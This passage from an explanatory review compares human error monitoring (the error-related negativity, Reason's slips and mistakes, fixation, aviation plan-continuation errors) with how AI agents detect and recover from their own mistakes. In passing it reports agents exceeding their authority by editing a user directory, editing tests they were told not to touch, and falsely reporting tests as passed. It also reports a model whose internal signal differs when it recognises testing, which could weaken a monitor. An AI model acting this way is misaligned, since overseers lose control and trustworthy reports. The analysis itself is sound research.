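An agent's log can be misleading in the same way. A longer passage of reasoning after an error message shows that the agent reacted to the message, but the agent may not have corrected anything.

### Conflict or disappointment?

There are two main explanations of the ERN. Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001), in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, proposed that the brain monitors for conflict between competing responses and uses it to judge how much control a situation needs. Their measure of conflict comes from the mathematics of neural networks. Counting each pair of responses once, it is

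$$\text{conflict} = -\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,a_i\,a_j$$

where $a_i$ is how active response $i$ is, and $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection between two responses. The connection is negative when each response suppresses the other. With two responses and $w = -1$, conflict is just the product of the two activations, so it is high only when both are active at once.

The numbers below are invented, but they show why an error would produce a burst of conflict.

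| | Right response | Wrong response | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct trial, at the key press | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Correct trial, 50 ms later | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Error trial, at the key press | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Error trial, 50 ms later | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 |

The brain goes on processing the letters after the finger has moved. On a correct trial, the extra processing strengthens the response the person has already made, so conflict disappears. After an error, it strengthens the correct response, so both responses are briefly active and conflict with each other. On this account, no part of the brain has to compare what the person did with what they should have done.

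Holroyd and Coles explain the ERN as a signal that things have turned out worse than expected. Their theory comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn from reward. If $V(s)$ is the reward expected in situation $s$, the reward-prediction error on moving to a new situation $s'$ is

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where $r$ is any reward received on the way and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Suppose a person expects to be right 90% of the time and a right answer is worth 1. They press the wrong key, and the chance of success drops to 0.1. No reward has arrived yet, so with $\gamma = 1$ the prediction error is $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$. On a harder task where they had expected to be right half the time, it would be only $-0.4$.

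*Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?* describes a proposed route for error signals in the brain. In this account, the basal ganglia detect that an outcome is worse than expected, and cells that release dopamine send this signal to the anterior cingulate cortex. The error-related negativity (ERN) appears when the signal arrives, and the cortex uses the signal to adjust how it selects actions.

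Both theories predict a dip after ordinary slips, so researchers need tests where the predictions differ. One test changes how much people expect to succeed while keeping the competition between responses the same, which should affect prediction error but not conflict. Another gives people bad news about an earlier guess, when no responses are competing. Researchers did find a dip after this kind of feedback, which seemed to support Holroyd and Coles. But according to *Updating the relationship of the Ne/ERN to task-related behavior*, later work reinterpreted it as the absence of a positive response to reward, so it may not be the same signal as the dip after slips. The review also describes the evidence linking dopamine to the ERN as mixed.

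The conflict account has difficulties too. People show an ERN when they watch someone else make an error, even though they aren't obviously choosing between two responses. The debate is unresolved, and both processes may contribute.

The dispute matters for recovery because the two signals would catch different errors. A conflict signal is useful only if the brain is still working out the right answer. A prediction error can show that things are going badly even when nobody knows the right action, as is often the case in long agent runs.

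### When the signal stops distinguishing errors

Gehring and Knight (2000), in *Prefrontal-cingulate interactions in action monitoring*, recorded the ERN in patients with damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex, which is on the outer side of the frontal lobe, some distance from where the ERN seems to originate. The ERN was larger for errors than for correct responses in healthy people, but the same size for both in the patients, whose corrective behaviour was also affected. Gehring and Knight concluded that the medial region depends on the lateral one to monitor actions.

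Ullsperger and von Cramon found something similar in seven patients with lateral prefrontal damage and nine with basal ganglia damage. Both groups had a smaller ERN than normal, so the signal differed less between errors and correct responses. The basal ganglia result fits the route that Holroyd and Coles proposed, though damage there could also disturb the signal in other ways.

The patients in Gehring and Knight's study still produced the signal, but it no longer differed between right and wrong responses. This might help explain the card-sorting results. Gläscher and colleagues associated damage in the right prefrontal cortex with a weak response to the word "wrong", and a patient whose brain reacts the same way to right and wrong responses would have less reason to change their behaviour. But nobody in these studies measured both the signal and card-sorting performance in the same patients,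 and a slip in a fast task is very different from a failure to abandon a rule.

### A progress signal in language models

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. At each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. Researchers can look for a direction in these activations along which some property increases.

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a direction that tracks how likely a model's current approach is to succeed. They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, and built the direction from 300 conversations in which a player tries to guess a hidden rule. The player rewrites a paragraph to satisfy the rule, such as "include a dash", and receives only "+1" or "−1" as feedback. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the player's turns so that the player always discovered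 the rule at a chosen point.

The researchers then took the first paragraph after the discovery and compared the activations before and after the word or mark that satisfied the rule. If the player writes "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it", the comparison is between the words after the dash and the words before it. Averaged over all conversations $C$, the difference is the value axis:

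$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\left(\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{\,c}_{\text{after}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{\,c}_{\text{before}}\right)$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activation over the relevant tokens at one layer. They measure the signal in new text by how closely its activations align with $\mathbf{v}$.

The axis separated "before" from "after" almost perfectly on 25 rules that the researchers had not used to build it. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Words after the dash always come later in the paragraph than words before it, so a direction that merely tracked position might also do well. The results on other tasks are more convincing:

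- On 455 questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, the signal was higher when the model went on to say that its answer was correct. Reversing the question to ask whether the answer was incorrect reversed the effect.
- The signal was lower in solutions where the model backtracked, with phrases such as "Wait" or "Actually", and it dropped sharply just before the backtracking.
- On 225 programming problems, the signal tended to be higher for correct code than for corrupted versions of the same code.

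The programming result also shows a weakness in the signal. The researchers corrupted some of the code by shortening variable names to single letters, which makes a program harder to read but leaves it working. The signal separated these versions from the originals more clearly than it separated code with real bugs. It therefore tracks, at least in part, how good the work looks, and could miss an agent's worst mistakes if they look fine.

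To test whether the signal affects behaviour, Jiang and colleagues steered the model by adding the axis to its activations, or subtracting it, while it worked. Steering towards high value made the model backtrack less, and its output more often stated that it would reach the right answer. Its code also had fewer lines and comments. Steering towards low value had the opposite effects, including long, rambling comments in the code. These results show that steering changed how readily the model expressed doubt about its approach, but not whether it recovered from errors, because it could also have backtracked from correct solutions.

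Steering towards high value produces something like perseveration, because the model stays with its approach whatever the problem. Training might have the same effect by accident. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", over other options. The preferred word had the highest value among the options in 21% of trials before training, which is about chance, and in 36% after. When the researchers asked some of these models to use their preferred word in variable names, the models explained their code less, as if they had become more confident, even though the choice of name didn't affect whether the code worked.

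They also studied a larger model that other researchers had trained to recognise when someone was testing it. Value was higher on prompts the model recognised as tests than on prompts from ordinary use. If this happened in an agent, an alarm based on this signal, with its threshold set during testing, might behave differently in real work.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that there are many reasonable ways to construct such an axis, and that they don't know whether larger models track value in the same way. Other work suggests that the basic finding doesn't depend on their method. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) identified a small set of "value neurons" that represent expected success, across several models and datasets. It also identified prediction-error neurons, which are more active when the reward is higher than the model predicted and less active when it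 is lower. Their activity tracks nearly the same thing as the signal in Holroyd and Coles's theory, though it arises differently.

Having such a signal does not guarantee recovery. Qwen3-8B, the model in which Jiang and colleagues found the value axis, recovered from only about 19% of its wrong steps in two tests of tool use (Li and Cai, 2026, *ReflectPO*). Li and Cai did not measure the axis, so the signal may have been absent during those errors, or present but with too little effect.

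### Errors in one's own work and in others'

A simpler way to study error detection is to show a model a mistake and check whether the model identifies it. Huang and colleagues reported in 2024 that models struggled to correct their own reasoning without external feedback on whether the answer was right. In the same year, Tyen and colleagues found that models were bad at finding errors but could often fix them once told where they were. However, *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, a 2025 benchmark of self-correction methods, found that these methods can improve accuracy.

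A model that leaves an error uncorrected may not know enough to see it, or may know enough and fail to use it. To separate the two, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave models the same error in two places. In one condition the user's message contains the error, for example that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model replies. In the other, Tsui inserts the error into the model's own unfinished answer and lets the model continue. The "blind spot" is the share of its correcting ability that the model loses in the second condition:

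$$B = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's own answer})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{same error from the user})}$$

On a set of school mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 97.4% of the time when the error came from the user and 65.5% when the error seemed to be the model's own. Its blind spot, the relative drop in accuracy, was $1 - 0.655/0.974$, or 33%. Across 14 open models that answered without a separate reasoning stage, the blind spot averaged 64.5% over all the tests.

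The next table gives the average accuracy of those models. The last column gives their accuracy when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in their answers.

| Problems | Error in own answer | Same error from the user | Own answer, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 50% | 91% | 96% |
| School mathematics, errors inserted | 18% | 88% | 80% |
| Harder mathematics, errors from real models | 20% | 62% | 50% |

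Adding one word recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the models often had the knowledge they needed. Tsui attributes the problem mainly to training data. Most of the ordinary fine-tuning examples Tsui examined contained no words such as "Wait" or "However", while examples written by reasoning models often contained dozens. Tsui then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples from a reasoning dataset, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. Its accuracy on the inserted school-mathematics errors rose from 2% to 36%. But its accuracy on the same errors from users fell from 65% to 56%, which makes the reduction in the blind spot look slightly larger than it is.

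Tsui also found a direction in the activations of two small models that separates errors in the user's message from errors in the model's answer. Shifting the activations towards the "user" side raised the untrained Llama's accuracy on those problems from 2% to 26%, while a random shift of the same size had almost no effect. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, so it seems to work differently. The design can't show that models distinguish their own work from other people's based on authorship alone, because an error from the user also comes at the end of a finished message, and starting a new reply may itself prompt the model to evaluate that message.

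Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, had a small blind spot or none. Most current agents use these models, so the 64.5% figure is probably a poor estimate for them.

Inserted errors are also easier to study than real ones but less representative. When Tsui took real mistakes from three small models and showed them to the same models as if from a user, the models corrected only 4–11% of them. The models had already got these problems wrong, so many were probably too hard for them. Presenting such errors as someone else's work helps a little, but the larger obstacle may be that the model can't find the right answer. If an agent's work is checked by a second copy of the same model, that copy will probably miss many of the same mistakes.

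*Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to tool use, which is closer to what agents do. Its benchmark, ReflecTool-Bench, has 968 dialogues involving 88 software tools, with errors planted in both the user's and the assistant's turns. In one task, a model criticises a dialogue between third parties. In the other, it has to detect and repair mistakes presented as its own earlier actions. The 12 models tested reliably identified the user's errors but struggled with the assistant's, and they did much worse when the assistant's errors were presented as their own.

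Telling a model to reflect doesn't necessarily solve this. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) asked eight frontier models to write science test questions that obeyed a set of rules, criticise their own work, and try again. The first attempts produced only about one valid question on average, and the second attempts were only modestly better, often breaking the same rule again. Reasoning models had no advantage, in contrast to Tsui's results, probably because Tsui's problems had a single correct answer while the question-writing task was open-ended. Performance on the question-writing task also got worse as it became more open-ended. Agents do both kinds of work, and only problems with a single correct answer give much reason to trust a model's self-correction.

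### How far the comparison holds

Both people and models can produce an error-related signal without changing their behaviour. The ERN can occur when a person is unaware of the error, and its link to later adjustments is uncertain. A model's activations may indicate low confidence while the model carries on. Recovery depends on whether the rest of the system uses the signal, which a developer can't establish just by detecting it.

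The ERN is a brief event tied to a single action, while the value axis is more like a running estimate of how well things are going. The nearest counterpart to the ERN would be a sudden fall in that estimate. Jiang and colleagues saw such a fall just before the model backtracked. However, they aligned their measurements with the backtracking rather than the original mistake. The model could have been wrong for a long time before the fall, so the result doesn't show how quickly the signal reacts to an error.

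Their origins also differ. The ERN appeared in recordings of people making errors, before anyone had a theory of it. Researchers built the value axis from a contrast they chose, using conversations written by another model, and a different contrast would have given a somewhat different axis. It is also unclear whether models acquire the signal from initial training on text or from later training.

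The progress signal may suit long runs better than the ERN would. In a flanker task, people know the right response but give the wrong one. The agent that renamed its account and messaged the wrong colleague was following a bad plan, and each command did roughly what the agent intended. A signal that detects slips might have missed this mistake. A running estimate of success could have fallen as the silence went on, if the agent had treated the silence as evidence.

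## Types of human error and how often people catch them

Researchers who study human error distinguish errors in carrying out a plan from errors in the plan itself. The agent's renaming of its account was roughly an error of planning. People often catch their own execution errors but find planning errors harder to see. Planning errors are probably the greater danger in a long run, where many later steps can depend on one wrong idea.

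### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The psychologist Donald Norman distinguished slips from mistakes in 1981, and James Reason published a fuller classification in his 1990 book *Human Error*. A slip is an action that doesn't match what the person meant to do. Reason's example in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* is switching on the kettle instead of the toaster. An agent makes a slip when it writes that it will delete a test folder but types the path of the folder next to it.

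A lapse is an intended step that never happens, usually because the person forgot it. For example, someone leaves the house without the letter they meant to post. Similarly, an agent might plan to back up a database before changing it, then change it without making the backup.

A mistake is a fault in the plan or in the belief behind it. For example, someone might take a cold remedy for an allergy, or an agent might rebuild a database to speed up a website when the delay comes from the network. Both may carry out every step perfectly. Reason, as quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, says that mistakes can go unnoticed for long periods and that people may dispute them even after noticing them, because the ideal plan isn't always obvious.

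Reason also distinguished errors from violations, which are deliberate departures from safe procedure. People usually commit violations for a reason that seems good at the time, such as speeding because they are late. Similarly, an agent might note an instruction not to edit the tests, then edit them because it can't get them to pass. *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) excluded violations from its study of pilots because people who break a rule on purpose don't need help noticing it. An agent that is excellent at catching its own errors could therefore still be unsafe, because it could break rules deliberately.

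A second classification comes from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, who sorted work by how much conscious control it needs.

| Level | What the person relies on | Everyday error | Agent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | a practised routine | driving towards the office on a day off | editing the usual settings file when the task names another |
| Rule | a stored "if this, then that" | changing the bulb when the fuse has blown | reinstalling a missing package when the program is looking in the wrong place |
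| Knowledge | reasoning about a new problem | misjudging how an unfamiliar boiler works | misjudging what an undocumented command does |

Reason placed slips and lapses at the skill-based level and divided mistakes between the rule-based and knowledge-based levels. These levels fit AI agents less well than the error types do. People do practised work with little attention, while a language model produces routine commands and new plans by the same process, though it may write out more reasoning for a plan.

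The visible result of an error rarely shows which type it was. Alexander examined 88 reports of aircraft flying at the wrong altitude and attributed 17 to slips, 42 to lapses and 29 to mistakes. In one slip, a captain correctly understood an instruction to descend to 8,000 feet but entered 3,000. Counting only the outcomes in an agent's logs will likewise mix errors that need different remedies.

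### How often people catch each type

Most of the detection rates come from small laboratory studies. In 1984, Carl Martin Allwood asked 16 people to think aloud while they solved two statistics problems. In 1987, Antonio Rizzo and colleagues had 16 people run a series of searches in a computer database, under two conditions. Alexander reports the results of both and matches Allwood's categories to Reason's. The table shows the share of errors that people missed.

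| Study | Slips (and lapses, in Rizzo's study) | Rule-based mistakes | Knowledge-based mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allwood | 13% | 48% | not given |
| Rizzo, first condition | 16% | 14% | 18% |
| Rizzo, second condition | 5% | 6% | 32% |

Allwood's figures show a large gap between the detection rates for slips and mistakes. Rizzo's show almost no gap in the first condition, and in the second only the rate for knowledge-based mistakes clearly differs from the others. The claim that people catch slips and miss mistakes is therefore too simple.

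The two studies agree more closely on how people notice errors. In Rizzo's first condition, people caught 72% of slips and lapses by suddenly recognising the error, but only 15% of knowledge-based mistakes that way. They caught 57% of those mistakes because a result looked strange. People can catch mistakes this way when a wrong plan quickly produces a strange result, as often happens in a database search, but a wrong plan in a longer task may produce ordinary-looking results for hours.

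Skipped steps seem to be especially hard to notice, since they often produce no result that could look wrong. Allwood's participants caught 69% of all their errors. Given the rates for the two main categories, they must have caught only about a quarter of the remaining errors, more than half of which were skipped steps.

People can be much worse at catching their errors in ordinary work. In a 1962 hospital study that Alexander describes, an observer recorded 93 medication errors by nine nurses, and the nurses noticed none of them. More than a third were omitted doses. The researchers estimated that about 51,000 such errors happened in a year, while staff filed 36 reports. Even harm to patients didn't reveal the errors, because staff attributed it to the illness or a reaction to the drug.

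Diary studies suggest that people are better at catching their own errors. Sellen's *Detection of Everyday Errors* draws on nearly 600 errors that 75 people wrote down, along with how they noticed them. They needed another person's help to notice only 15.6%. But people can't write down errors they never notice, so diaries are useful for comparing ways of noticing errors but little help in estimating how many go unnoticed.

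### Crews in nuclear plants and aircraft

The best-known evidence on misdiagnosis comes from nuclear power, where in 1984 David Woods studied experienced crews handling simulated plant emergencies. The crews often corrected their own errors in carrying out an action, but when they misdiagnosed the state of the plant, the error tended to last until someone from outside pointed it out.

*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) describes a later synthesis by Woods and others of several studies of simulated and real emergencies. The synthesis found that corrections to a wrong view of the plant came mainly from other crew members who brought a fresh point of view. This is good evidence that people with a fresh view help, though emergencies are unusual work, and a crew under time pressure may hold on to a diagnosis that it would question if it had more time.

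Alexander's study of airline pilots gives a different result. She analysed 245 reports that pilots sent to a confidential US incident database, and recorded who caught each error. Air traffic controllers caught more than half. The pilots who made the errors caught 14% of their slips, 26% of their lapses and 19% of their mistakes. There was no statistically significant difference between error types in who caught them.

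This doesn't necessarily contradict the laboratory results. A pilot who enters the wrong altitude and corrects it a second later has nothing to report, so the slips in the database are mostly the ones pilots didn't correct right away. Woods and colleagues cite Rasmussen's warning that the errors in incident reports are the ones nobody caught in time. Slips were also the rarest type in the reports, at 20%, which is consistent with pilots fixing most of them at once. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes earlier cockpit research in which pilots often misread instruments or used the wrong control, and often noticed before any harm was done.

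Alexander found that pilots caught half of their own knowledge-based errors, about a fifth of their skill-based errors and a tenth of their rule-based errors. This goes against Reason's prediction that skill-based errors would be the easiest to catch. There were only 24 knowledge-based errors, so the figure for them could easily be off. Still, pilots may watch results more closely when they know they are in an unfamiliar situation. If so, the riskiest mistake is confidently applying a familiar rule to a case it doesn't fit.

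Routine checks caught half of the omissions that crews noticed themselves. These checks don't depend on anyone suspecting a problem, so they suit errors that give no sign.

### Why a wrong diagnosis can hide itself

To notice an error unaided, a person has to compare what happened with what they expected. The expectation comes from their intention and their beliefs. After a slip the intention is still sound, so the result conflicts with it, as when the captain wanted 8,000 feet and the display showed 3,000.

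After a mistake, a person's expectation comes from the same wrong belief as their action, so the two can agree perfectly. A mistake can also remove the evidence that would reveal it. Alexander describes a captain who delayed raising the nose for landing because he was waiting for the automatic height announcements at 30 and 20 feet. He didn't know that the system skips them when the aircraft is descending too fast. The silence matched his belief that he was still too high, and the aircraft landed very hard.

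Even evidence that does conflict may not be enough. Suppose a doctor is 90% sure of a diagnosis $D$, which is odds of 9 to 1, and then sees several independent test results that are each twice as likely if the diagnosis is wrong. Each result halves the odds, so after $n$ of them

$$\frac{P(D \mid n \text{ results})}{P(\text{not } D \mid n \text{ results})} = 9 \times \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{n}$$

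A doctor who starts out 90% sure of a diagnosis should be 82% sure after one weak result against it and 53% sure after three, and should think it probably wrong only after the fourth. Keeping the diagnosis for a while is therefore reasonable. But if the doctor dismisses each result as a faulty reading and goes back to 90%, no number of weak results will change the doctor's mind.

A colleague with no opinion starts at 50%, and the first result lowers their estimate to 33%. This may partly explain why a fresh observer helps. The drawback is that the doctor's 90% might rest on good evidence the colleague hasn't seen.

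A wrong diagnosis can also do more damage than a slip. Woods, Pople and Roth (1990), in *The Cognitive Environment Simulation as a Tool for Modeling Human Performance*, describe wrong intentions as a source of common-mode failures, where one cause defeats several safeguards together. For example, an operator who has misread an emergency may switch off each safety system in turn, each time for what seems a good reason, while a slip may affect only one valve.

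### Fixation

Psychologists call it fixation when people fail to revise their view of a situation as new evidence comes in. The first view is often reasonable given what they knew at the start. Woods and colleagues use the label only when the behaviour persists over time and there were cues that could have prompted a revision. Requiring such cues helps to separate fixation from plain ignorance.

In 1990, Véronique De Keyser and Woods described three forms:

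- **"This and nothing else."** People stick to one strategy and repeat the same actions or checks. They often see that nothing is improving and carry on anyway.
- **"Everything but that."** They jump between many explanations and never consider the right one.
- **"Everything is O.K."** They explain away the signs of trouble, or don't react to them at all.

The crash of Flight 173 near Portland, which killed ten people, is close to the first form. According to an article quoted in *human factors research seems very relevant to rationality*, the captain and officers became so absorbed in a landing-gear problem that they ran out of fuel, though the gear had been down the whole time.

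Only the first form reliably looks like perseveration. An agent with the second form would try something new at every turn. The agent that waited 81 turns for a reply showed elements of the first and third forms, because it repeated one action and treated the silence as normal.

Woods and colleagues also describe a case from heart surgery. The patient's blood pressure was high, so the team used an automatic infusion device to give a drug that would lower it. The device sounded an alarm, and the team found a closed valve in the tubing, opened it and restarted the device. Nobody knew that the device had been assembled so that the drug would run freely once the valve was open. The device measured flow by counting drops. The drug was now running in a continuous stream with no drops to count, so the alarm sounded again with the same message, which seemed to mean that nothing was flowing.

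By then the blood pressure was falling, and the team switched the device off, which cut its power but did not stop the drug. The upper blood pressure reading fell from above 160 to below 60. When the team searched for a cause, they saw that the device was off and ruled it out. They found the bag of drug almost empty only when they went to hang another bag beside it. The patient suffered no lasting harm.

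This case resembles "everything but that", because the team considered other causes and excluded the right one. Woods and colleagues discuss the case as a problem of attention and don't call it fixation. The display was misleading, a metal shield hid the level in the bag, and the low pressure needed urgent treatment. A better display might have helped more than a more flexible team.

The team also contained the harm by choosing the right drugs to raise the blood pressure, and only later found out why it was low. People can therefore do part of the repair without a correct diagnosis, and an agent that can't explain a fault may still be able to limit the damage.

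### The value of a fresh observer

Fixated people often see the answer as soon as someone shows it to them, which suggests they had the knowledge but weren't using it. To counter fixation, Woods and colleagues suggest bringing in someone with a different background, having part of a team form its view separately, or assigning one person to argue against the current diagnosis. They also recommend displays that show whether people are getting closer to their goal.

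These remedies depend on the observer not sharing the history that produced the wrong view. A newcomer who is told "the device is off, so it isn't that" before looking may lose most of the advantage of a fresh view. An outside reviewer of an agent's work may have the same problem if they read the agent's own account first.

Too much questioning can also hinder recovery. Woods and colleagues note that some alarms are false, and that a person whose attention keeps shifting may never form a complete picture. Good recovery lies between constantly shifting attention and fixation, and the best point probably depends on how often the alarms are right.

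### Carrying on with the plan in aviation

A plan-continuation error happens when a pilot keeps to a plan despite signs that it needs changing. The pilot usually had good reasons for the plan at first, but conditions then got worse. This error resembles perseveration more than most errors do, although the cues may be vague and the pilot may never get clear feedback that the plan has failed.

Accident studies suggest that plan-continuation errors are common. NTSB's *A review of flightcrew-involved, major accidents of U.S. air carriers* (1994) examined 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the US safety board had cited the crew. Tactical decision errors contributed to 25 of them, according to Orasanu and Martin's *Errors in Aviation Decision Making* (1998). A handbook passage reprinted in Minnesota Flyer's *Did you know* (2019) credits Orasanu and colleagues with finding that about 75%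 of tactical decision errors leading to accidents were plan-continuation errors. That figure is a share of these decision errors, not of all accidents.

*Pressing the Approach* (Berman and Dismukes, 2006) discusses a NASA study of 19 accidents, including the 1999 crash of American Airlines Flight 1420 at Little Rock. The crew knew from the start that thunderstorms could affect the landing, and they saw lightning before they began the approach. They had left more than two hours late and judged that they had time to land before the storm arrived (NASA, 2009). As the wind reports got worse, they discussed whether it was legal to land but not whether to continue the approach.

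The crew was therefore using the new information to answer a narrower question. An agent can do the same if it reads every error message carefully and adjusts its commands but never checks whether the approach can work. So careful reactions to each result are poor evidence that a crew or an agent is reviewing its plan.

AVweb's *Why Smart Pilots Crash* says that the bias gets stronger as the task nears its end. Agents might likewise be most reluctant to stop near the end of a long run, but a result from pilots is weak evidence about agents.

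The main objection to these figures is that hindsight inflates them. Investigators know that the flight crashed, so every earlier cue looks like a warning. Woods and colleagues raise the same problem with fixation, since someone has to decide afterwards which cue "should" have changed a person's mind. According to the NASA timeline, airline crews normally weave around storm cells and hold or divert if necessary, but they usually land. The Little Rock crew was largely doing what other crews did.

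Accident files also leave out the flights that continued and landed safely. Suppose 1,000 crews meet the same worsening weather, and 950 of them continue. Five of those crash, while the 50 crews that divert all land safely. Every accident in the files then involves a crew that continued, even though more than 99% of the crews that continued were fine. Continuing was still riskier in this example, but much less foolish than it would seem from the accident files alone.

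To judge fairly whether a crew should have continued or diverted, researchers need to compare the outcomes of crews that made each choice with the same information. They can rarely do this for accidents. It should be easier for agents, because researchers can keep the logs of successful runs and restart an agent from the same point many times. Anyone who reads a failed run backwards will have the same hindsight problem as an accident investigator.

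### How the human types map onto agents

The table below matches the human types, by behaviour alone, to the terms people use for agent failures.

| Human type | Nearest agent failure | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | wrong path, wrong value or badly formed command | Well, if the agent had stated the right intention |
| Lapse | dropped step or forgotten instruction | Partly. The instruction may still be in the text the model reads |
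| Rule-based mistake | standard fix applied to the wrong problem | Well |
| Knowledge-based mistake | false belief about the system, or a bad plan | Well |
| Fixation | perseveration on one diagnosis or strategy | Partly. "Everything but that" involves no obvious repetition |
| Plan-continuation error | over-persistence | Partly. A pilot can usually still divert without help |
| Violation | unauthorised action, or passing a test by a forbidden shortcut | Partly. The log may not show whether the agent took the rule into account |
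| Error from fatigue | none | Agents don't get tired, though their performance can fall as the context grows |
| None | invented result, such as reporting a test that the agent never ran | People also make things up, but these classifications have no separate place for it |

Invented results are the most serious gap. All the ways of noticing errors described above depend on comparing an expectation with what happened. If an agent writes that the tests passed when it never ran them, the false result matches its expectation, and anyone who relies on its report gets the same false evidence. A person who did this knowingly would commit a violation. With a model, it is often unclear whether the false report is closer to a lie or a slip.

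Renaming the account is also hard to classify. It was a mistake if the agent wrongly concluded that the new name would help it reach Alex, but closer to a violation if it recognised that it had no authority to edit the user directory.

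## What the logs of failed agent runs show

Researchers can compare failed agent runs with successful ones to find out how often an agent finishes a task despite making a mistake. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed answer in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. They studied 2,518 runs and released a selection of them as a benchmark called TRAVERSE.

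### Labelling the runs

The agent had to fix a problem in a real software project in 565 of the runs, complete a task in a Linux terminal in 1,851, and analyse biological data in 102. The software and terminal runs averaged around 30 steps, and the longest took 200. Their agents used models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced, so the exact rates below are probably out of date.

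Human annotators looked for the first error in each run. A step counted as an error only if it committed the agent to something, was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and led away from a solution. Just reading a file, for example, could not be an error. Judging each step by what the agent knew reduces the hindsight problem that accident investigators face, though the annotators could still see the rest of the log.

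Two annotators marked each run independently, and a third settled disagreements. To measure how well the first two agreed, Rahman and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_o$ is how often the annotators agreed, and $p_e$ is how often they would have agreed by chance. Kappa was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step the mistake was. If chance would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.77 means they agreed about 88% of the time. That is good agreement on a task so difficult that the best of six frontier models picked the right step in fewer than a third of the software and terminal runs. For the science runs, though, the annotators also saw suggestions from a language model. Their instructions were to check every step themselves, but seeing the same suggestions could still have made them agree more.

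The runs fall into four groups. Rahman and colleagues give two of the counts exactly, and the other two follow approximately from their percentages.

| | First mistake marked | No first mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Task solved | 343 | about 800 |
| Task failed | about 780 | 588 |

They count a run as recovered if the agent solved the task despite a first mistake. This is stricter than the definition used so far, because it excludes runs where the agent gets back on track but later fails for another reason. It is also looser in one way, because it includes runs where the agent solves the task but leaves damage behind.

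The 588 failed runs with no first mistake make up about 43% of all failures. According to Rahman and colleagues, these runs went wrong gradually, through several weak decisions rather than one clear error. A score based on recovery from a first mistake doesn't cover them.

### After the first mistake

Agents did not recover from their first mistake in 69.5% of the runs that had one. In 38.5%, their written reasoning never acknowledged the mistake. Most of the agents that did acknowledge it had first received an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. A wrong step made the next step more than ten times as likely to be wrong.

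Language models judged whether an agent had noticed its mistake by reading the reasoning that followed. Rahman and colleagues consider 38.5% a lower bound, because the judges need visible reasoning. It could also be too high, because an agent that changed course without saying so would count as never having noticed. They describe the results on recovery and noticing as "directional", meaning the general pattern is more reliable than the numbers.

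They also report that agents carried on without correcting the mistake in 72.6% of these runs. This figure includes agents that repeated an action unchanged, but also those that made new errors, declared the task finished or never checked their work, so it is not a rate of perseveration. All three problems (not recovering, not noticing the mistake and carrying on) occurred together in 13.7% of runs, compared with about 19% expected if they were unrelated.

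A silent failure is a failed run whose last step looks correct, so the ending doesn't show what went wrong. By the annotators' labels, 84.1% of failed software and terminal runs were silent. This figure is partly a result of the labelling, because a run with no labelled first mistake has no incorrect steps, so its last step automatically counts as correct. Without those runs, the published counts imply a silent share of roughly 70%. Some of these endings may not be misleading, since an agent that truthfully reports that it couldn't finish might also end on a correct step.

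Silent failures matter for supervision because a person who reads only the end of the log will miss most of them.

### Why software agents recovered more often

Agents on software tasks missed their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time. Agents on terminal tasks usually noticed their first mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues call the terminal work "computer use", though the agents typed commands and did not click on a screen. In the small set of science runs, agents tended to miss the mistake and fail the task.

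Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Suppose a software agent misunderstands a bug and writes the wrong fix. It runs the project's tests, one fails, and it edits the code until they all pass. The tests have led it to a working fix, though it may never write that its first idea was wrong. In a terminal task, an error message can show that a command failed without showing what would work instead, and often nothing confirms that a second attempt has solved the problem.

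If this is right, an agent can recover without explicitly noticing its error, as long as something in its environment keeps rejecting wrong answers. A good recovery rate on software tasks may then depend heavily on the tests. The same agent could do much worse at work where nothing checks the result, such as writing a policy or reorganising a company's files.

The explanation is plausible but untested. Nobody gave the same agents the same tasks with and without tests, and the terminal tasks may simply have been harder. Rahman and colleagues found the same general pattern under four different harnesses and concluded that the harness matters little. That evidence is weak because the harnesses ran on different tasks, and a harness designed to help agents recover might still help.

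About three-quarters of the first mistakes came from terminal runs, so the overall rate of 69.5% mostly reflects terminal work. With equal numbers of software and terminal mistakes, it would be about 55%.

Rahman and colleagues compared agents that noticed their first mistake with agents that did not, looking at software and terminal tasks separately. On software tasks, both groups recovered 76% of the time. On terminal tasks, agents recovered 18% of the time if they noticed and 16% if they did not. Combining the two kinds of task would make noticing look harmful, because most of the agents that noticed were doing terminal tasks, where recovery was rare either way.

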